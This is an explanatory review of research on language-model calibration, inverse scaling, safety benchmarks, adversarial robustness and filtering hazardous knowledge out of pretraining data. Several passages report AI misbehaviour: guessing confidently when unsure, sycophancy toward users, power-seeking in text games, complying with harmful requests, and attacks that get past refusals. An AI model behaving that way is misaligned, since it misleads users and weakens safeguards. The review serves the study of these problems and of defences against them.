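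OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Both hallucination papers reprint these measurements. Most recent work finds that models are overconfident. The training objective could explain this. If a model's best answer is right 60% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns that answer a probability of 60%, whereas a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always gives that answer.

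Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern on seven benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which was calibrated after fine-tuning on examples but overconfident after either reinforcement learning or preference training. The models in each comparison shared a starting point, which suggests that the training objective caused the differences in calibration.

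Reward models and the chat format add to this. According to the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the reward models that stand in for human judges often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

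*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a result that fits less well. Before reinforcement learning, every model it tested on mathematical reasoning had an average gap between confidence and accuracy above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence, and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned. Differences in how the teams measured confidence may explain the conflict, and a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little without a description of how confidence was measured.

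### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the survival of false statements after post-training that aims to remove them to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

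They propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. If the chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it does better to answer.

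*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed follow-up by the same team, gives examples from newer models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the instructions stated how the test scored errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate model.

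The team also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when it judged that its two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, because the safeguard discarded some correct answers. A developer who compared each model with and without the safeguard by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard.

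This shows that common tests penalise a useful safeguard, but not that the tests caused the guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A stronger way to check for an effect would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they invent facts. Scoring also does more to explain why a model gives an answer than why the answer sounds certain, since a grader that looks only for the right date could give full credit for "probably 30 September, but I'm not sure".

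Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposed fix. It treats every error as equally bad, although a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than a wrong acronym. It also leaves out other ways of signalling doubt, such as asking a question or omitting a detail.

### Restoring calibration

If rewards for correctness cause overconfidence, changing the reward should reduce it. One option is to have the model state a confidence *c* with its answer and score it with the Brier score described above. The penalty is (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 at full confidence, 0.25 at 70% and 0.24 at 60%, so it is lowest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared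 several rewards on three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, and Brier-type rewards produced good calibration. The main exception was a model that often failed to follow the required answer format.

Models that reason at length need confidence estimates at more than one point. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The early estimates collapsed to a handful of values when everything was trained together, so the method trains them first. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. Choosing among several sampled answers using confidence from only the reliable stretches beat a majority vote by 6.1 points.

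*BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach. *Know When You're Wrong* instead fine-tunes the model on examples after reinforcement learning, which brings back the cross-entropy objective. These methods can make a model's confidence more accurate, but someone still has to act on it, for instance by having the model abstain when its confidence falls below a set threshold.

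## What larger models know about values and harm, and how they behave

Base models' semantic calibration doesn't improve much as they become more accurate, but other safety-relevant abilities might. To test which ones do, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran ordinary benchmarks and safety tests on dozens of models and checked whether the more capable models also scored as safer. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, which a developer can do with any safety test on which larger models automatically do better.

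### Scoring and ranking the models

The team collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, for 27 base models and 26 chat models (models post-trained for conversation). They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

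$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. The resulting single number accounted for 78% of the variation in benchmark scores among base models and 71% among chat models. For chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

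The last step compares the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 by safety. Four of them differ by one rank (*d* = 1), so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly opposite ones −100%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

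### Which safety scores rise with capability

The team arranged every safety score so that higher means safer. A negative correlation therefore means more capable models did worse. The last column gives results from Ren and colleagues' NeurIPS version of the study, which used 22 chat models and slightly different capability benchmarks.

| Test | What a higher score means | Base models | Chat models | Chat models, conference version |
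|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better understanding of long passages | 91% | 89% | – |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 70% | 82% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA | More true answers, fewer common misconceptions | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less reliance on stereotypes | 31% | −37% | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful play in text adventure games | −48% | −50% | 48% |
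| Sycophancy | Less agreement with the user's stated views | −66% | −67% | −73% |
| WMDP | Less knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −91% | −89% | −86% |

The first three correlations are as high as those between ordinary capability benchmarks. Researchers use QuALITY to study scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. But QuALITY is a reading test, so a method that raises scores on it may only make models better readers.

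Hazardous knowledge has the strongest negative correlation in the table. WMDP measures knowledge about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the team inverted its accuracy so that knowing less counts as safer. Models that know more about other subjects also tend to know more about these. Ren and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable, even though some safety scores rise.

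For calibration, the answer depends on the measure. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation with accuracy was 96% for the Brier score and only 20% for calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The reason is that the Brier score combines two things:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\text{average of }(p_c - c)^2}_{\text{calibration error, squared}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_c(1-p_c)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

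Here *c* is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24. One that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a better score, 0.09, though both are perfectly calibrated. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as improved calibration when only accuracy had improved.

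The 20% figure is specific to MMLU. On PIQA, the test of everyday physical knowledge, the correlation between accuracy and low calibration error was 48%, and on a set of medical exam questions it was 39%. Calibration error is still correlated with accuracy, though much less than the Brier score is.

### Knowing and doing

ETHICS measures a model's capability to recognise moral considerations, while the sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI measure its disposition, or how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why ETHICS scores rise with capability and the other two don't.

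BBQ, a test of social bias, has two parts. In the first, the passage contains the answer, so the model only has to read it correctly, and scores have a 77% correlation with capability for chat models. In the second, the passage leaves the answer open, and the model has to avoid answering with a stereotype. Scores on this part correlate only weakly with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the first part as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators included it as a comparison for the second.

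They also warn readers never to rely on an intuitive distinction like this one without measuring the correlation. In their own results for chat models, the correlation within ETHICS was 75% for questions about utilitarianism but 39% for questions about deontology (duties and rules), so even moral knowledge doesn't all improve at the same rate.

The evidence on behaviour is even less consistent. MACHIAVELLI has separate scores for power-seeking, harm to others' wellbeing and ethical violations. Their correlations with capability were −46%, −50% and −53% in one version of the study and +46%, +48% and +55% in the other. The sizes are so similar that the difference probably comes from how the team handled the sign of the scores, not from how the models behaved. The conference version concludes that power-seeking decreases with capability, while the other version's figures imply the opposite.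 The scores also changed little from model to model, so MACHIAVELLI is poor evidence either way. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ also changed sign between versions. Of the three behavioural tests in the table, only sycophancy gave the same result every time.

Post-training can also change how a disposition varies with capability. These are the correlations for three tests of whether models refuse to help with harm:

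| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing direct harmful requests (HarmBench) | −66% | −18% |
| Refusing them when the prompt tries to bypass safeguards (HarmBench) | −79% | −31% |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval 2) | −20% | 40% |

Among base models, the more capable ones complied more with harmful requests. These models haven't been trained to refuse, so a more capable one probably just writes a more usable answer. Among chat models, the relationship was weaker, and it reversed on the cyberattack test, where more capable models refused more, perhaps because they are better at recognising what the request is for. If so, this ability made behaviour safer only after post-training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

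### What the correlations leave open

The sample is small, with 26 chat models. If we treat them as independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −84% to −38% for the sycophancy correlation. For ambiguous BBQ, the range is −66% to +2%, which includes zero. The true ranges are wider because the models aren't independent, since eight of them are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes.

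The study also can't show that capability causes any of these changes. Among base models, the correlation between capability and training compute was 96.5%, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. Chat models also differ in post-training, and a developer that can afford a larger model can usually afford more work on its behaviour. The team did not compare models by pretraining loss. The models came from different developers with different training data, and the evidence above shows that loss predicts task scores poorly across such models.

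A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If every model scored between 90% and 91% on a safety test, the correlation could still be 100%.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. When the team added OpenAI's GPT-4o to the capability ranking, it came out clearly above every open model in the sample. Today's best models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so the trends may not extend to them.

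In the conference version, Ren and colleagues argue that a strong positive correlation between general capabilities and a safety property is good news, since further scaling may largely solve the problem, and that researchers should concentrate on problems scaling won't solve. They add that a high correlation may not be enough to fully achieve a safety property. For example, models could keep improving on ETHICS questions and still make moral mistakes too often for the jobs they are given.

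### Why a better imitator can be less truthful

Scores on TruthfulQA now rise with capability, but the benchmark first became known for the opposite result. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

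Larger models were generally less truthful, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. The largest GPT-Neo/J model (an open imitation of GPT-3) was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest GPT-3 model answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest repeated the superstition that you would have seven years of bad luck.

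Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false answer. A model may get a multiplication wrong because it hasn't learned the pattern in its training text, and a lower loss should reduce such errors. It may also answer falsely because it has learned a false pattern from that text. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods, and a lower loss should make them more common.

Suppose 60% of the texts that raise the mirror question go on to mention bad luck. A weak model might give that continuation a probability of 20%, while a perfect predictor would give it 60%. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so the perfect predictor would answer falsely almost every time. The error wouldn't count as excess loss, because the predicted probability matches how often the texts mention bad luck.

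Two features of the test exaggerate the effect. The first is that an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" gets full marks. Small models often gave true but useless answers, while larger ones said more. With the prompt that raised GPT-3's truthfulness to 58%, only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness can't help. On that version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million.

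The other is how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used what they had learned to write 380 more. This puts the largest GPT-3 model in particular at a disadvantage, but it can't easily explain why the trend appeared in other model families. Larger models also did better on ordinary trivia questions written in the same form, so the form wasn't the problem.

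By 2024, the correlation with capability was strongly positive even among base models, which have had no training in honesty. Ren and colleagues offer two explanations. The questions had been public for three years and may have leaked into training data, or more capable models may have become able to tell facts from human misconceptions. The two teams' multiple-choice tests also differed, and the later base models had far more training.

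When base models wrote their own answers, truthfulness still rose with capability (correlation 75%), but the share of informative answers fell (correlation −49%). Some of the apparent gain in truthfulness may therefore have come from answers that said less.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize and U-shaped curves

The TruthfulQA result prompted a search for other tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, with a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants submitted a set of text-completion examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), the prize tasks show that larger models can use their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading cues.

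The trend often reversed in still larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results on 11 of the contest's tasks for Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one.

A U-shaped curve makes sense if a model learns a misleading pattern before it learns when the pattern doesn't apply. A middle-sized model may have learned the mirror superstition, while a larger one may also have learned that a question in a factual quiz calls for a literal answer. The quantization hypothesis gives a reason to expect this order, since the exception comes up less often than the rule.

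Putting one worked example in the prompt made the trend on every inversely scaling task either U-shaped or flat. Asking the model to write out its reasoning turned many of the U-shaped trends into steady improvement. The larger models must have been capable of these tasks, so their original failure was partly one of disposition. But people had to write the examples by hand for each task, which they can do only for failures they already know about.

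The contest's organisers reply that, despite the recovery, large PaLM models still score below small ones on some tasks. A falling score may recover with the next model, but developers can't tell when it will by testing models at the bottom of the curve.

### Are base models sycophantic?

Sycophancy has not yet shown a similar recovery. Ren and colleagues used a test that Ethan Perez and others published in 2022. In it, a person describes themselves and their opinions, then asks a question. The sycophantic answer is the one that person would prefer. Perez and others reported that larger models gave this answer more often, even before any reinforcement learning from human preferences.

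If that is right, pretraining alone can produce flattery, and the training objective plausibly explains why. People often write to those who share their views, so clues about one person's opinions help to predict the reply. A model with a lower loss should be better at using these clues. It needn't have any tendency to please, because agreement may be the most likely continuation.

The blogger nostalgebraist disputed the finding in 2023 after testing OpenAI's base models and seeing almost no sycophancy at any size. On that view, post-training causes most sycophancy, because people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them.

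The −66% correlation across Ren and colleagues' 27 base models supports the trend that Perez and others found, but it doesn't show whether base models are sycophantic at all. With two possible answers, a model with no preference would agree with the user half the time. If the weakest model agreed 50% of the time and the strongest 54%, with the others in order between them, the correlation would be −100%, yet no model would be noticeably sycophantic. The training text of recent base models also includes many conversations with AI assistants, so these models may have picked up an assistant's habits before post-training.

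### Inverse scaling since 2025

Researchers continue to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 problems (about 8%) from five benchmarks, none of which concerned safety. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The share was highest for a set of yes-or-no reading questions (11.3%) and lowest for science and mathematics questions from MMLU (3.9%). Larger models will do worse on some problems by chance, so the true share may be smaller.

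In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models' predictions are logically consistent. For example, "alcohol" is a sensible ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink", so it should be an unlikely ending when "not" is removed. Models learn the first pattern directly from ordinary training but get no direct signal about the second, because people rarely write the false version.

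Their method turns each prediction into the probability that the model treats a word as an acceptable continuation, and then calculates how likely the predictions are to satisfy a logical rule. Suppose the model accepts "alcohol" with a probability of 0.9 after "not safe" and 0.6 after "safe". The chance that it accepts the word in the first sentence and rejects it in the second is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. Random guessing would satisfy the rule a quarter of the time, so the score is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

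$$\frac{0.36 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.15$$

Richardson and colleagues report that current base models do poorly on these tests and that larger ones satisfy certain rules less often than smaller ones. A larger model may associate "driving", "safe" and "alcohol" more strongly without giving the negation enough weight. A base model that accepts both sentences has learned which words go with danger but hasn't reliably learned which claim is true. These tests measure single predictions, so a model that reasons in writing before answering might still reach the right conclusion.

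More reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

### Robustness and safety training

A robust model keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters the input to mislead it. In Ren and colleagues' study, scores on older robustness tests rose with capability. The correlation was 82% for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions designed to be difficult. More capable chat models tended to score lower on three tests of resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards, with correlations between −28% and −43%.

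Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by comparing models within the same family. They fine-tuned base models to classify text, for example as spam or genuine email, and then ran automated attacks on them. They measured the share of correctly classified texts that the model got wrong after the attack. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models went up to 14 billion.

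In models without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when models compared the lengths of two words. The smallest and largest models were almost equally accurate on unaltered spam (98% and 99%), so ordinary test scores would not have shown how easily an attacker could mislead them.

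Safety training changed the pattern. When Howe and colleagues tested post-trained Qwen2.5 models on harmful requests, the smallest refused 56% before any attack and the largest 98%, and resistance to attack rose steadily with size. Ren and colleagues found negative correlations instead, possibly because they compared chat models from many developers, whose safety training differed.

The team then tried adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model on altered inputs labelled with the right answers. Each round added 200 new examples designed to mislead the current version of the model. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

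Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become as robust as smaller ones, so they learned more from each example. They needed more compute in total because each round uses more in a larger model. Where larger models started out more robust, adversarial training didn't widen their lead. Larger models were more robust when the attack changed slightly after training, but no model was reliably robust when it changed a lot.

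At any given model size, attackers had the advantage. If defenders doubled the compute they used for adversarial training, attackers could restore their success rate by less than doubling theirs. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. The trend comes from spam detection with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and extending it to a frontier assistant assumes that developers keep increasing adversarial training along with model size.

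## Dangerous knowledge gained in pretraining and its removal by data filtering

The argument for transfer applies equally to unwanted abilities. Learning to predict a paper on dangerous viruses lowers a model's loss, just as learning to predict a recipe does. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the more capable models also had more knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

That correlation doesn't show where the knowledge came from, because the models differed in many ways. Researchers can test this directly by training two models the same way, except that one model's data excludes text on one subject. If models learn a subject by learning to predict text about it, the filtered model should have a higher loss on text about that subject and answer fewer questions about it correctly, while its other abilities stay about the same.

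### Removing whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning about biological threats, and measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology questions from the WMDP test described above. The questions cover facts related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

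A language model first extracted specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject. Any document containing at least two of the terms counted as suspect, and 8.42% of the pretraining documents did. The team then removed either all the suspect documents or only those that a small classifier also flagged. In the midtraining data, the classifier reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

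WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when chance is 25%. The team therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and the other hides the options and checks which answer the model finds most probable, adjusted for length. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Filter | Biothreat, options shown | Biothreat, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
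|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Terms only, with the classifier added in midtraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Terms and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden, but they still scored 9 to 10 points above chance when the options were shown. With the options shown, filtering removed only about half of the original model's advantage over guessing.

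Some of the remaining performance may be skill at multiple-choice tests. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the midtraining data to try to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False documents are unlikely to have taught the models the right answers, and the team suspects that the documents' biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

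The paper reports no damage to unrelated abilities. The strictest filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, but MMLU includes some biology. Another filter raised LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, by 7 points. Removing biology probably didn't cause that gain, which may come from chance variation between training runs or from the documents the team used to replace the filtered ones. An experiment with swings this large can't detect a general decline of a point or two.

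Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both training sets had the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because the 2.9-point drop is a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. That advantage was only 8.7 points, so there was little knowledge to remove.

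MMLU scores and perplexity on prose and code did not change significantly. Results on mathematics were noisier, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others. The 33% figure comes from one of several settings the team tried.

The same study shows that it is hard to judge a filter before training a model on its output. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on a test set of AI-written documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged.) But when the team used it as a second step after the smaller classifier, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the AI-written ones in the test.

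### Removing single tokens

Documents often mix subjects. An article about growing vegetables may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any real dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

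In one study's educational web text, 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The study's document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. The filter therefore discarded a lot of useful text and still missed medical passages in the documents it kept.

To label tokens, the pair used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma 2 models and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Finally, they trained a classifier, which needs much less compute, on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

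Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never receives them as input.

The main measure compares how much compute the filtered and unfiltered models need to reach the same loss on medical text:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used by the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

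For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. All the models had the standard ratio of training data to parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. On medical text, the model trained with token removal was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the model trained with document filtering was about as good as one with 330 million.

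The change in loss is smaller than these ratios suggest, because loss falls slowly with compute. If medical loss fell with compute to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% higher loss. The 7,000 figure also seems to extend the curve beyond the models compared, since the smallest had 61 million parameters and would have used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute.

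Loss is also a slightly unfair test of loss masking, because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so ability changed along with loss. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

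Written answers also showed the difference. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. An AI judge found that token filtering made medical answers less correct, by a factor of 10 according to one part of the paper and up to 20 according to another.

Filtering became more effective as models grew, because medical loss fell more slowly with compute in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. It still fell, so a much larger filtered model could learn some medicine. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering could instead become less effective with scale if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

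Some examples will always slip through the filter. The study's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

Removing dangerous knowledge could also weaken a model's ability to recognise dangerous requests, since it may need to know something about a subject to recognise a request about it. In this experiment, the filtered models could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered ones. When trained to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

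A likely reason for the better result is that a model can learn to refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar words, but this wouldn't help it make finer distinctions. Models trained with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a filtered model might refuse a whole subject when only part of it is dangerous.

### Confining knowledge to one part of the network

A developer may want to keep dangerous knowledge available to some users. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, is meant to store that knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. During training, documents labeled hazardous update only a reserved group of parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters to produce the safer model or keep them for the full one.

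Reserving parameters for a subject could make labelling errors less harmful. Once those parameters hold most of what the model knows about the subject, training on an unlabelled document about it may mainly strengthen them. With filtering, a document that the filter misses can affect the whole network. Shilov and others tested a variant in 2025 by trying to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reported a better trade-off than filtering when some labels were wrong. This is promising, but the result comes from a small model trained on an encyclopedia and may not hold for a frontier model, where hazardous and ordinary skills may depend on the same parameters.

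### Why the total loss barely changes

These experiments report losses and scores by subject, not in total. The total loss weights each subject by its share of the text, so removing a rare subject hardly changes it. If a subject makes up 1% of the text and its loss rises by 0.5 nats while the loss on everything else stays the same, the total rises by 0.005 nats. That is about a seventh of the reduction expected from doubling Chinchilla's parameters and data. Removing a subject as common as medicine would have a larger effect, but knowledge of biological threats comes from a small part of the web.

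### A genome model trained without human viruses

Filtering also works on data other than text. Evo 2, which Brixi and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence as a language model predicts the next token. The team left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, which excluded every virus that infects humans.

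The model's perplexity on the excluded viruses remained high. DNA has four letters, so a model that gave each letter equal probability would have a perplexity of 4, or a loss of 1.39 nats per letter. The model also did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, although its predictions for many other proteins were useful. High loss and poor task performance went together, as they did for medicine in the text models.

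This is weaker evidence than a comparison between two otherwise identical models. Some viral genomes may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them, because their sequences vary more. But the poor results on mutations make it unlikely that this explains the whole gap.

Researchers have found that the effects of data filtering can be partly undone, although O'Brien and colleagues found them far harder to reverse than safeguards added after pretraining.

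### Knowledge in the prompt and in neighbouring subjects

A filtered model can still read and apply facts that filtering removed if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. Their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

A model with a search tool could therefore look up what its training data left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the person could often use the search tool directly, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a task that requires combining many papers, where the model contributes reading and reasoning. A company that runs its model on its own servers could also make use of this ability by connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted researchers only.

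A model may also infer the missing knowledge from related facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using 135-million-parameter models and an invented world of drugs and health effects. They counted statements that a drug causes an effect as safe, even if the effect was harmful, because patients need to know about side effects. They counted statements as unsafe if they started from a harmful effect and named a drug to cause it.

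After the team removed all the unsafe statements, the models refused direct requests for them, but two ways of getting around the refusals still worked 31% and 43% of the time. The models had apparently learned the facts in the safe direction and reversed them. When the team also removed every statement about harmful effects, both rates fell close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

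Li and colleagues built this world so that each unsafe statement was the reverse of a safe one, which makes the missing knowledge unusually easy to recover. Recovering real hazardous knowledge may require many more steps, or practical details that nobody has written down. But there is still a trade-off wherever the safe and dangerous parts of a subject overlap. A filter that removes only the dangerous part may leave enough for a capable model to reconstruct it, and a broader filter removes more useful knowledge.

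O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. They expect it to work less well on dispositions, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, because these don't depend on any particular fact. Filtering text about AI systems raises different questions, since it aims to change how a model behaves.

### From test scores to real-world harm

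WMDP measures whether a model knows certain facts. Causing harm takes much more, including materials and practical skill. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure biological risk directly, so a large drop in a model's score doesn't show that risk has fallen by the same proportion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of the practical effect of AI assistance. The researchers assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The main outcome was completion of a set of core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group achieved, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

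The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate runs from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI nearly doubled the rate. The trial is evidence against the idea that access to these models was enough to let most novices do the work. It provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who might benefit more from the same information, and current models are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025.

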